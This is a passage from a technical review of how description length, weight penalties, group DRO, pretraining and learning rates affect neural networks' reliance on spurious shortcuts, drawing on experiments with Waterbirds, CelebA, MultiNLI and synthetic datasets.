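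The learner selects the robust model only within a certain range of penalties, which depends on the amount of data. The range is about 0.13 to 2.8 at 10,000 examples and 1.25 to 28 at 100,000. In some cases the learner does not select the robust model at any penalty. For example, if that model took 4,500 bits to describe instead of 1,000, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex model at about 16,300 examples. Changing $\beta$ multiplies the number of examples at every switch by the same factor, so the learner would still skip the robust model.

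The penalty also affects memorization. A model could use the background rule and store a list of the training images that break it. If 5% of the images are exceptions, the list takes about 0.29 bits per training image, as much as correcting the labels afterwards. At $\beta = 1$, the total is about the same with or without the list. At $\beta = 5$, the list adds five times as much to the total as it saves by removing errors, so the total is lower when the model gets the minority examples wrong.

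Practitioners usually add the weight penalty to the mean loss, not the total. Dividing the two-part total by $N$ gives $D(p) + (\beta/N)L(p)$, so the penalty strength $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta/N$. If weight size behaved like description length, keeping $\lambda$ fixed while adding data would be equivalent to raising $\beta$ in proportion to $N$, and the extra data would never move the learner away from the shortcut. But weight size also depends on a feature's scale, which need not affect how many bits a rule takes.

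The equivalence between a stronger penalty and a smaller training set also holds only in expectation. A training set of 2,000 examples contains more accidental patterns than one of 10,000, and a fivefold penalty on the larger set doesn't add those patterns. The equivalence thus identifies the rule with the lowest expected penalized description length, but it doesn't predict how well a network trained under either condition would perform.

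### Measuring description length by prequential coding

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed the description length of a neural network. Listing all its weights at full precision would take far too many bits, most of which have little effect on the predictions, so they used prequential coding, which sends a model without listing its weights.

The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including any random choices. The message then proceeds as follows:

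1. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction.
2. The receiver decodes the label, and both train their copies of the network on it.
3. The sender encodes the next label using the updated prediction, and they repeat the process to the end of the data.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network. The message cost more than it would have if both had started with the final network, because the early predictions were worse. This excess serves as the estimate of the final network's description length:

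$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the network available just before label $i$. If a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 300 labels and 0.1 bits after that, the estimate is $300 \times 0.9 = 270$ bits. A feature that takes 3,000 labels to learn would cost ten times as much. In practice, researchers send the labels in blocks, because retraining the network after every label would take too long.

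The message contains only labels, so it is not obvious that the excess measures the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but "not rigorous". In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues proved that, on average, the excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, using a code based on how often training produces those weights when the labels vary. The proof needs a condition that fails when a network underfits, or memorizes so much that its weights nearly identify the labels. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 images, three of 99 networks had a negative excess, which cannot be a description length. All three were small networks with very strong weight decay that had barely fitted the training data, so the measure can fail under heavy regularization.

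The estimate also depends on which data the researchers use to score the final network. Random yes-or-no labels take at least 1 bit each to send on average, but almost no bits once the network has memorized them. Subtracting the final network's loss on the training data therefore counts the memorized labels as part of the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract its loss on new data. By their measure, random labels contribute almost nothing, because the network has learned nothing from them that helps with new examples. Marty and colleagues also used loss on unseen data, so their estimates mostly reflect general patterns rather than memorized minority examples.

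### Predicting when a network switches

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST. The task was to decide whether a digit was 5 or higher. Each digit was red or green, and the colours had opposite meanings in the two environments. In some versions, a watermark (a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge) showed which environment the image belonged to.

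In their first main setting, three-quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always predicted it. Encoding the labels using colour therefore took about 0.81 more bits per label than using the digit. The theory implied that the model would switch from colour to digit as the training set grew.

In the second, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit gave the right answer only 85% of the time. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that could identify the environment from the watermark could use the colour to predict every label. To do this, it had to memorize 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment. The theory implied a switch from the digit to the watermark.

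To calculate the expected switches, they trained networks on images in which only one feature predicted the label, and measured each feature's description length by prequential coding. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, because a network may learn the rough outline of a digit before its finer details. Separately, they trained new networks on the original images with different numbers of examples. They then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images, much as Shah and colleagues had done, and looked for the training-set size at which a different feature began to matter most.

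The predicted and observed switches had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. Making the colour less reliable made the network switch to the digit earlier, and adding more watermarks delayed its switch away from the digit. In the second main setting, the network relied most on the digit at intermediate amounts of data, so collecting more data eventually made it less robust.

This is good evidence that how fast a network learns each feature separately can predict which one it will use when both are present. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize description length, because the predictions came from the learning curves of the same type of network and a simpler theory might fit as well. For example, a network might use whichever feature would give it better predictions at that amount of data. That rule would probably also produce switches that correlate with the observed ones.

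Each candidate model used a separate set of features, so the theory predicted sudden switches, but the real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switch. Natural images usually contain many partly predictive features that interact, and the model that minimizes description length may combine them. The data were also semi-synthetic, and the networks had only two hidden layers, because every point on a learning curve required training a network from scratch. Weight decay stayed at 0.0001 throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of $\beta$.

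### Simplicity depends on the learner

A rule that is short in one description language can be long in another. Even the theoretical ideal, Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of programming language, because it is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Some researchers regard Solomonoff induction, an approach to prediction based on such programs, as a universal foundation for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that it is not universal, and that every learning method has built-in assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

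In prequential coding, the language is the starting network together with its training procedure, so changing either one changes the description length of every rule. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining may help by shortening the description of robust features. A model that has already learned to recognize animals needs few further bits to use their shape. Donoway and colleagues similarly distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The model may perform equally poorly before either kind, but the first may need far less information.

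In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether a feature's description length after pretraining predicts its use after fine-tuning. They wanted to explain why BERT, an early language model, relied on word overlap even when it had the information it needed. After fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". Word overlap went with the label "entailment" in 90% of the relevant training examples. Yet a classifier could identify who did what to whom from BERT's internal activations more than 90% of the time.

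That classifier is a probe, and its accuracy does not show how easily the model can use a feature. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, pointed out that probes can be similarly accurate on real linguistic properties and on random labels. They proposed also measuring description length, which reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Lovering and colleagues used prequential coding to measure the description length of the core and spurious features. The spurious feature's description length divided by the core feature's is the core feature's relative extractability, which is above 1 when the core feature is easier to detect.

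They first tried this without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors even when only 0.1% of the training examples were minority examples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network failed even with many minority examples. The measured description length was about 290 bits for the first core feature and 398,000 for the second. The second figure exceeds the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels with no model at all, because the early classifiers overfitted and made confident errors. It is evidence that the feature was hard to learn, but it isn't a realistic description length.

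They then fine-tuned five language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of core and spurious features. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of minority examples that gave nearly perfect results. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer minority examples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. If the core feature was easier to extract, the models tended to use it even when the two features always occurred together in the fine-tuning data.

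The pattern was less clear for a model that used GloVe, which provides pretrained vectors for single words but not for whole sentences. Lovering and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between relative extractability and the model's average test score, compared with 0.79 for BERT. The GloVe model could learn only 11 of the 20 core features even by themselves, so it often did not have two usable features to choose between.

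Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not establish cause and effect. They compared features within each model, and those features differed in more than description length. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested the effect of pretraining more directly, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. A linguistic rule and a surface pattern explained the fine-tuning data equally well. The models tended to follow the linguistic rule only after pretraining on a large amount of text.

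Lim and colleagues made a similar comparison with images, training ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied mainly on colour when it started from random weights, but mainly on the animal when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats. The task and data were the same, so the starting weights caused the difference. Pretraining does not always prevent shortcut learning, however, since the ResNet-18 that favoured the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA was also pretrained.

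The relationship also seems to hold when fine-tuning uses rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the core feature was present and negatively if it was not. Across three tasks in which the core feature was progressively harder to extract, the minority share needed for the model to handle minority prompts well rose from 1% to 5% to 50%. In the hardest task, a large minority share also made the model do badly on prompts containing both features, possibly because it had learned to write negative text every time. The researchers excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only training that was at least partly successful.

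A mathematical model shows one way in which pretraining can make features cheaper. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied a linear network that forms the weight on each input by multiplying adjustable numbers from two layers. They proved that fine-tuning without an explicit penalty finds the solution with the lowest total cost among those that fit the data, and that the cost of using an input depends on its weight after pretraining. If both layers start at the same scale $c$ and fine-tuning begins with the output layer at zero, a small new weight $z$ costs about

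$$\frac{z^2}{4\left(c + \sqrt{c^2 + b^2}\right)},$$

where $b$ is the weight the input had after pretraining. With $c = 0.1$, an input that pretraining ignored costs about 5.5 times as much to use as one to which it gave a weight of 1. With some other starting scales, pretraining has no effect on the costs. They measure the cost by the size of weights instead of bits, but the result supports the same idea that earlier training can change what counts as simple.

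Pretraining can therefore change the effect of a stronger penalty. In the three-model example, suppose it shortens the robust model's description from 1,000 bits to 200. At $\beta = 5$, the robust model overtakes the shortcut at 2,000 examples instead of 18,000, so the penalty no longer brings back the shortcut at $N = 10{,}000$. But pretraining may also shorten the description of clues to the environment. If the complex model's description fell to 300 bits as well, it would overtake the robust model at 10,000 examples instead of 400,000 at $\beta = 5$, and the penalty would no longer keep the complex model from being chosen at $N = 100{,}000$.

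## What happens when the weight penalty is raised in trained networks

The effect of a stronger weight penalty depends largely on how much the training loss counts minority examples. On Waterbirds, a very strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% when the network was trained on average loss. When the loss concentrated on the worst group, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with the same penalty. Milder penalties had smaller effects, sometimes in the opposite direction. Some experiments changed the learning rate along with the penalty, so they do not isolate the penalty's effect.

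### A strong penalty under two losses

The Waterbirds figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, who compared average-loss training with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) in the 2019 paper that introduced the dataset. Group DRO minimizes the mean loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ is a group, such as waterbirds on land, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that the group's examples have more influence on the next training steps. It needs to know the group of every training example, which means that somebody has to identify the spurious feature in advance.

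The experiments started from pretrained ResNet50 networks and raised the weight penalty $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, the hair-colour task. Separate runs kept the usual penalty but stopped training early, after one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. BERT training on MultiNLI also stopped early, after 3 passes instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, first on the training data and then on the test data.

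| Dataset and loss | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average loss | 100.0 → 60.0 | 35.7 → 21.3 | 7.1 → 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 100.0 → 76.9 | 97.5 → 84.6 | 74.2 → 86.0 |
| CelebA, average loss | 99.9 → 41.1 | 40.4 → 37.8 | 14.2 → 25.0 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 100.0 → 41.1 | 93.4 → 86.7 | 85.1 → 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, average loss | 99.9 → 65.7 | no benefit | 78.6 → 66.0 |
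| MultiNLI, group DRO | 99.0 → 66.4 | no benefit | 83.3 → 77.7 |

(Some early-stopped networks did better on test data than in training. The training figures probably average over a pass during which the network was still improving.)

With the usual settings, both losses produced networks that fitted almost every training example but still did badly on the worst group. This is expected because a network with almost no loss on any example also has almost no loss on any group, so group DRO has little to correct. Group DRO still had a 17-point advantage on Waterbirds. However, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found no advantage in their own fully trained networks, which scored 68.5% with group DRO and 68.9% with the average loss.

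The strong penalty kept both kinds of network from fitting all the training data, and their worst-group accuracies then diverged widely. This gap was barely visible in average accuracy. For networks trained on average loss, average test accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds and rose from 94.8% to 95.8% on CelebA. Someone tuning the penalty by average accuracy on CelebA would therefore have chosen the strong one.

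The evidence of harm is better for Waterbirds than for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy fell by 39 points on Waterbirds but only 3.3 points on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for a similar network, so the CelebA drop could be chance. The strong penalty did not help average-loss training on CelebA, but it accompanied a gain of 46 points under group DRO.

### Shortcut use or plain underfitting

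A network can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on a shortcut. A strong enough penalty makes every network predict badly, and the errors may fall on a rare group for other reasons. For example, a network that always answered "landbird", the correct label for about 77% of the Waterbirds training images, would score 0% on waterbirds on land without using the background.

The average accuracy of the strongly penalized Waterbirds network, 95.7%, shows that it still recognized most waterbirds on water. This group makes up 22% of the weighted average. Even if all the network's errors outside the waterbirds-on-land group fell on waterbirds on water, it would have recognized at least 84% of them, compared with 21.3% of waterbirds on land. The birds are of the same kinds and only the backgrounds differ. With the usual penalty, the network recognized at least 89% of waterbirds on water,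 by the same calculation, and 60.0% of those on land.

The early-stopped network is a more extreme case, with an accuracy of 6.7% on land and at least 76% on water. Its average accuracy of 93.8% is close to the 95% that the background rule alone would reach.

The two explanations are harder to separate on CelebA. About 85% of the training images show people without blond hair, and blond men are the smallest group. A network that predicts "not blond" too often would do badly on blond men whether or not it used gender.

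### Why the loss reverses the effect

Under average-loss training with the strong penalty, the network's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%, or 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The 36 it misclassified are less than 1% of all training images, so getting them wrong adds little to the average loss.

The choice of loss can determine whether a weight penalty favors a background rule or a shape rule. Suppose that switching from the background rule to the shape rule lowers the loss by 2 on each of the 240 minority images and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The mean loss over all 4,795 images then falls by about 0.1, but the loss of the worst group falls by 2. If the shape rule adds 0.5 to the weight penalty, the switch raises the sum of loss and penalty under average-loss training but lowers it under group DRO.

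Suppose that the network memorizes a single waterbird on land, using a correction that lowers the loss on that image by 2 and affects no other image. The mean loss falls by 0.0004, and the group's mean loss falls by 0.036. A penalty of more than 0.036 for each such correction therefore rules out memorization under either loss. Group DRO would still lead to the shape rule, because one set of weights lowers the loss on all the minority images. This would explain why group DRO worked only with the strong penalty, since with a weak one the network could reduce the worst group's loss by memorizing its images.

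The group-DRO figures fit this account reasonably well. The strongly penalized network had a test accuracy of 84.6% on waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues report that this was 15.4 points below its training accuracy, so it classified every training image in that group correctly. On the largest group the gap was only 1.0 point. Some of what the network learned from the 56 training images of waterbirds on land did not carry over to new images, but far more of it did than with the usual settings.

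Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant, reduced the remaining gap. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group even after its loss has fallen to the level of the others. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA. The adjustment would have no effect in average-loss training, because it would add a constant that doesn't depend on the network's predictions.

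Group DRO also helped when information about the groups was imperfect. One CelebA test replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups instead of 4. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, well below the 86.7% with exact groups but about twice the result of average-loss training.

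No tested combination of penalty strength and stopping time brought average-loss training close to group DRO, even when the network was chosen for its worst-group accuracy on validation data. The best average-loss networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Sampling every group equally often, which has nearly the same effect as giving minority examples a larger weight, reached 88.0% and 83.3%.

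### Sweeps with reweighted and balanced data

The 2019 experiments compared only a few penalty strengths. In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-9}$ to 100 in logistic regression on 10,000 random combinations of image features. They used Waterbirds and an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. Each artificial example had 100 noisy copies of the label and 100 less noisy copies of a spurious attribute that matched the label in 90% of examples.

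They repeated the sweep with three kinds of training:

- With the average loss, worst-group error was high at every penalty.
- With the reweighted loss, worst-group error was lowest at a strong penalty, where the model no longer fitted all the training data. Average error was lowest with almost no penalty.
- With balanced data, worst-group error was fairly low at most penalties.

Reweighting has no lasting effect on a linear model that can fit every example, by the maximum-margin argument given earlier. When the penalty is strong enough to force some errors, the example weights in the loss determine which errors the model makes. Balanced data contain little of the correlation that shortcuts depend on, so it makes sense that the penalty mattered less there.

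This is the cleanest of the sweeps because the image features were fixed and penalized logistic regression has a single best solution that doesn't depend on the learning rate. It confirms that a strong penalty helps when minority examples count more. It gives less support to the claim that a strong penalty harms average-loss training, because those models also did badly with almost no penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues compared $\lambda = 0.1$ with weak or no regularization across model sizes, including for neural networks on CelebA, average-loss training gave "similar or worse" worst-group error.

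They also varied the penalty and model size together. A stronger penalty reduced the harm from overparameterization under the reweighted loss, up to a point, but had only a modest effect on models too small to fit the training data. At $\lambda = 10$, large models did better than small ones on both Waterbirds and the artificial data. On CelebA, however, a small neural network still had the lowest worst-group error at $\lambda = 0.1$.

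### Mild weight decay and the features underneath

Izmailov and colleagues studied much weaker penalties under average-loss training. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks with weight decay of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, using the same learning rate schedule each time. They measured worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer. The accuracy after retraining shows how much the network has learned about the core feature.

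For the networks as trained, some decay was generally better than none. On CelebA, the network without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the strong penalty hurt performance. The 5-point gap on CelebA is not large for an experiment of this kind, given that the standard deviation over three runs at the default decay was 2.1 points.

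After last-layer retraining, the CelebA network trained without weight decay performed best. Zero decay was also close to the best setting on the other datasets except FMOW, where the task is to identify the type of building or land use in satellite images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that decay can make the last layer rely less on spurious features but does not consistently improve the features themselves.

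They came to a similar conclusion about group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO reached 90.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and retraining the last layer did not improve on that. For a network trained on average loss, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1%. So most of group DRO's advantage seems to come from how the last layer weights the features. A strong penalty may help it mainly by preventing that layer from fitting minority images one at a time.

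Waterbirds is a poor dataset for testing whether a penalty stops a network from learning the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on any Waterbirds training images, fitted only a new last layer on balanced data, and got 88.2%. The network had already learned most of the bird features it needed from ImageNet. A network that had to learn its core feature from scratch might lose much more under a strong penalty.

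### A stronger sweep on BERT

Neither 2019 result on ResNet50 held for BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. Early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% with group DRO. With average-loss training, accuracy stayed at about 66%, so early stopping did not harm BERT as it had harmed the image networks.

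Izmailov and colleagues raised the weight penalty as high as 100 under average-loss training. Besides the two measures of worst-group accuracy, they tested how well a new last layer could detect the spurious feature, which is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". All results are percentages.

| Weight decay | Detecting negation words, worst group | Worst group, retrained | Worst group, as trained | Average accuracy |
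|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 82.3 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 43.0 | 74.5 |
| 10 | 66.0 | 39.9 | 23.4 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 59.3 | 28.9 | 15.2 | 57.0 |
| 100 | 53.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 46.4 |

At a weight decay of 10 or more, the network is mostly underfitting. Average accuracy falls steeply, and the network's features carry less and less information about both negation words and the relation between the sentences. Its low worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts.

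The rows for decay 1 and 3 are more informative. As decay rose from 0 to 3, negation words became almost 11 points easier to detect, while the core feature became almost 8 points harder to read. Worst-group accuracy fell by 23 points and average accuracy by only 8. One would expect this if the penalty favoured the simpler feature, since spotting a word is much easier than working out whether one sentence contradicts another.

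Another possible reason is that weight decay erases part of what BERT learned in pretraining. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight, including the pretrained ones, by the learning rate times the decay. Given the batch size, learning rate and length of training, decay alone would shrink the original weights to about 72% of their size at a setting of 1, 38% at 3 and 4% at 10. A BERT network with no pretraining scored 94.9% on detecting negation words and 45.4% on the worst group after retraining. In the network with a decay of 3, the hard feature may therefore have suffered most because it depended most on pretraining. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights instead of from zero would help to separate these explanations.

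Both sets of BERT experiments used a model far smaller than current language models and tested a single spurious feature, so they are weak evidence about how a penalty affects shortcuts in today's systems.

### When nothing contradicts the shortcut

In all the experiments so far, at least a few training examples contradicted the shortcut. Shah and colleagues varied the penalty on data with no such examples. They trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Each example had one linear feature and many 7-slab features, and each of these features predicted the label perfectly. Their usual penalty on such data was 0.0000005. They compared a penalty of 0.01 with a weaker one, listed as 0.001 in the text of their appendix and as 0.0001 in the table.

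At both penalty strengths, shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, and shuffling all the slabs had no effect. Relaxing the penalty did not make the networks use the slabs, which rules it out as a simple remedy. The result cannot show whether a stronger penalty makes shortcut learning worse, because the networks already relied entirely on the linear feature at the weaker setting.

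A switch to the slabs was more plausible in Shah and colleagues' noisy version of the data, because the slabs there predicted the label better than the linear feature did. They searched over weight decay, learning rate, batch size and momentum, and kept the networks with the best validation accuracy. A network that used the slabs could have reached 100% accuracy instead of 95%, so the search would have selected one if any setting had produced it, but no setting did.

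Bell and Sagun also varied weight decay, using data with no deliberate shortcut. In combined tasks like the one with flowers and carnivores, they measured the accuracy gap between the easy and hard parts and divided it by the gap between networks trained on each part separately. A ratio above 1 means training on both parts together widened the gap. For a ResNet-18, the ratio across 30 such tasks was about 1.19.

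Weight decay had almost no effect on this ratio, although the researchers had expected more decay to push the network further toward the easy part. They suggest that the penalty's effect may depend on the model and dataset. The ratio did change with training time, peaking early at around 1.2 and then settling a little above 1. This is consistent with the poor results of early stopping under the average loss on Waterbirds. Penalizing how sharply the network's output changes with its input, instead of the size of its weights, brought the ratio below 1 at every setting tested.

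These results are consistent with the Waterbirds experiment. The hard part of each task made up half the training data, so getting it wrong would have raised the average loss a great deal. In the Waterbirds experiment, the penalty lowered accuracy on images that made up only about 1% of the training data.

### Two papers from 2025

More recent papers agree that weight decay affects shortcut learning, but they don't agree on a simple rule for setting it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studied methods that receive masks marking the parts of an input that a model should ignore. The paper varied the weight decay and the share of training examples with masks on the DecoyDERM dataset. For the four methods that used weight regularization, worst-group accuracy was closely tied to the weight decay and did not vary with the share of examples with masks. Weight decay hardly affected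 a method designed to work without weight regularization.

If weight decay accounts for most of the differences in worst-group accuracy, comparisons between remedies for shortcuts can mislead, because a method can look effective due to its decay setting rather than the extra information it uses. The paper ranks weight decay and the strength of the penalty for using masked regions among the most critical settings on complex datasets.

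*Elastic Representation* (2025) penalizes the network's internal representation of the images instead of its weights. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this gave much better worst-group accuracy than average-loss training with weight decay, with little loss of average accuracy. As the penalties grew, accuracy on people with blond hair rose and eventually exceeded average accuracy. Penalties that are too large would overwhelm the classification loss. Stronger regularization can thus favour minority groups even when the training objective does not single them out, if it restrains something other than the size of the weights.

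### The learning rate changes too

ResNet50 uses batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread. If all the weights feeding into a batch normalization layer double, the rescaling cancels the change and the network computes the same function. A penalty can therefore shrink these weights without making the function simpler. It still affects training, because a training step of a given size changes a smaller weight by a larger proportion, so a stronger penalty acts partly like a higher learning rate.

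Because of this interaction, Sagawa and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each penalty, taking the highest that kept training stable. On Waterbirds, they raised the penalty by a factor of 10,000 and lowered the learning rate by a factor of 100, from 0.001 to 0.00001. On CelebA, they raised the penalty by a factor of 1,000 and lowered the learning rate by a factor of 10.

At a lower learning rate, the loss moves the weights less at each step, which is similar to training for less time. Early stopping alone lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7% under the average loss and raised it to 86.0% under group DRO. Slower training could therefore account for some of the change attributed to the strong penalty in the table. The explanation based on which errors add little to the loss would still apply, since it requires only that the network cannot fit everything.

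The interaction also makes it hard to say which experiments regularized more. In ordinary gradient descent, the penalty shrinks the weights at each step in proportion to the learning rate times $\lambda$. For the strong penalty on Waterbirds, this product was 0.00001. Izmailov and colleagues used a penalty of at most 0.01, a hundredth as large, but their learning rate started at 0.003, which makes the product 0.00003. Their strongest setting therefore shrank the weights three times as fast at first, yet they did not find the collapse in worst-group accuracy that the 2019 experiment did.

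The last layer is an exception, because no normalization follows it and a penalty on its weights directly limits the network's output. This fits the finding that decay mainly changed how the last layer used the features. To separate the effects of the penalty and the learning rate in the rest of the network, researchers would have to vary both over a full grid for each loss. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) left CelebA out of their widest sweep because finding a learning rate for each penalty would have taken too much computation.

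## Regularizers other than weight penalties

Several regularizers that do not penalize weight size have reduced reliance on shortcuts, but their success depends on what they restrain and on the dataset. High learning rates gave consistent gains on artificial datasets and produced networks that were easier to compress. Penalties on a network's outputs worked well in some tests, but often only after careful tuning on data where the shortcut fails. Penalties aimed at suspected shortcuts can remove core features if nobody knows which features are core and which are shortcuts.

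### High learning rates

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. A large learning rate regularizes training without adding a penalty to the loss. The large steps keep training from settling into solutions where small changes in the weights raise the loss sharply.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on the average loss at a range of learning rates, stopping short of those that made training break down. In most experiments they used no weight penalty and trained until the network labelled every training example correctly. They worked mainly with four altered image datasets, each with ten labels:

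- Colored MNIST, where the label is the digit and the spurious feature is its colour
- Double MNIST, where the label is the digit on the left and the spurious feature is a brighter digit on the right
- MNIST-CIFAR, where the label is the object in a photograph and the spurious feature is a digit beside it
- Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the label is the object and the spurious feature is the type of image distortion

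Minority examples made up 2.5% of the training data in the first two datasets and, for most networks, 10% in the others. In the test data, the spurious feature did not predict the label.

Higher learning rates raised test accuracy on all four datasets. A ResNet-18's accuracy varied with the learning rate from 68.3% to 91.5% on Colored MNIST, 85.4% to 95.6% on Double MNIST, 26.2% to 47.5% on MNIST-CIFAR and 35.2% to 47.8% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The effect depended on the architecture. On Colored MNIST, accuracy varied by 31 points for a ResNet-50 but by under 4 points for a fully connected network.

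The same pattern appeared on a dataset with no images. The label was whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and the spurious feature was whether a shorter string did. Accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 85.7%.

The gains on natural images were smaller. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for a pretrained Swin Transformer, a network that processes images in patches, ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. Group DRO had reached well over 80% on that dataset, although with a different network. Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without adding a spurious feature. The networks' predictions depended less on background pixels when the learning rate was high. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has labelled the spurious features in those datasets.

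These results affect how to read the strong-penalty experiment on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues also used a much lower learning rate there, which can by itself increase reliance on a shortcut. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) found further support for this in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, where they compared eight training methods on a dataset with several spurious features. Every method did best with the highest of three learning rates and a very weak weight penalty, even group DRO, which had needed a strong penalty on Waterbirds.

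### Learning rate compared with other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings for the ResNet-18, one at a time. Besides the L2 penalty, they tried:

- an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them to zero
- focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently
- sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much

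The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each sweep, in per cent.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 24.3–47.5 | 88.1–96.4 |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7 | 24.2–47.1 | 86.8–97.1 |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3 | 24.7–46.1 | 87.6–95.9 |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8 | 25.9–40.4 | 85.0–95.9 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 68.7–91.0 | 26.3–34.1 | 85.7–95.8 |
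| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3 | 46.9–48.3 | 96.7–97.8 |

A high learning rate had little advantage in accuracy over a well-chosen L2 penalty, and the two worked best together. The best penalty came within three points of the best learning rate on two datasets and slightly exceeded it on Double MNIST. Sharpness-aware minimization did nearly as well on both digit datasets but much worse on MNIST-CIFAR. Each result is the best from its sweep on test data, so someone who could not measure accuracy without the shortcut might not find the same settings.

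An L2 penalty helped under the average loss, unlike on Waterbirds, possibly because Barsbey and colleagues generally trained until the network fitted every example. A penalty strong enough to keep the network from fitting minority examples would have violated that condition. The ResNet-18 also uses batch normalization, so a stronger penalty acts partly like a higher learning rate.

### Why confident mistakes help

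Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of high learning rates to confident mistakes on minority examples. Early in training, networks learn the spurious feature at any learning rate. At a high rate, the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network makes very confident predictions, including wrong ones on minority examples. The logistic loss on a wrong prediction grows roughly in proportion to the network's confidence, while the loss on a correct one shrinks exponentially.

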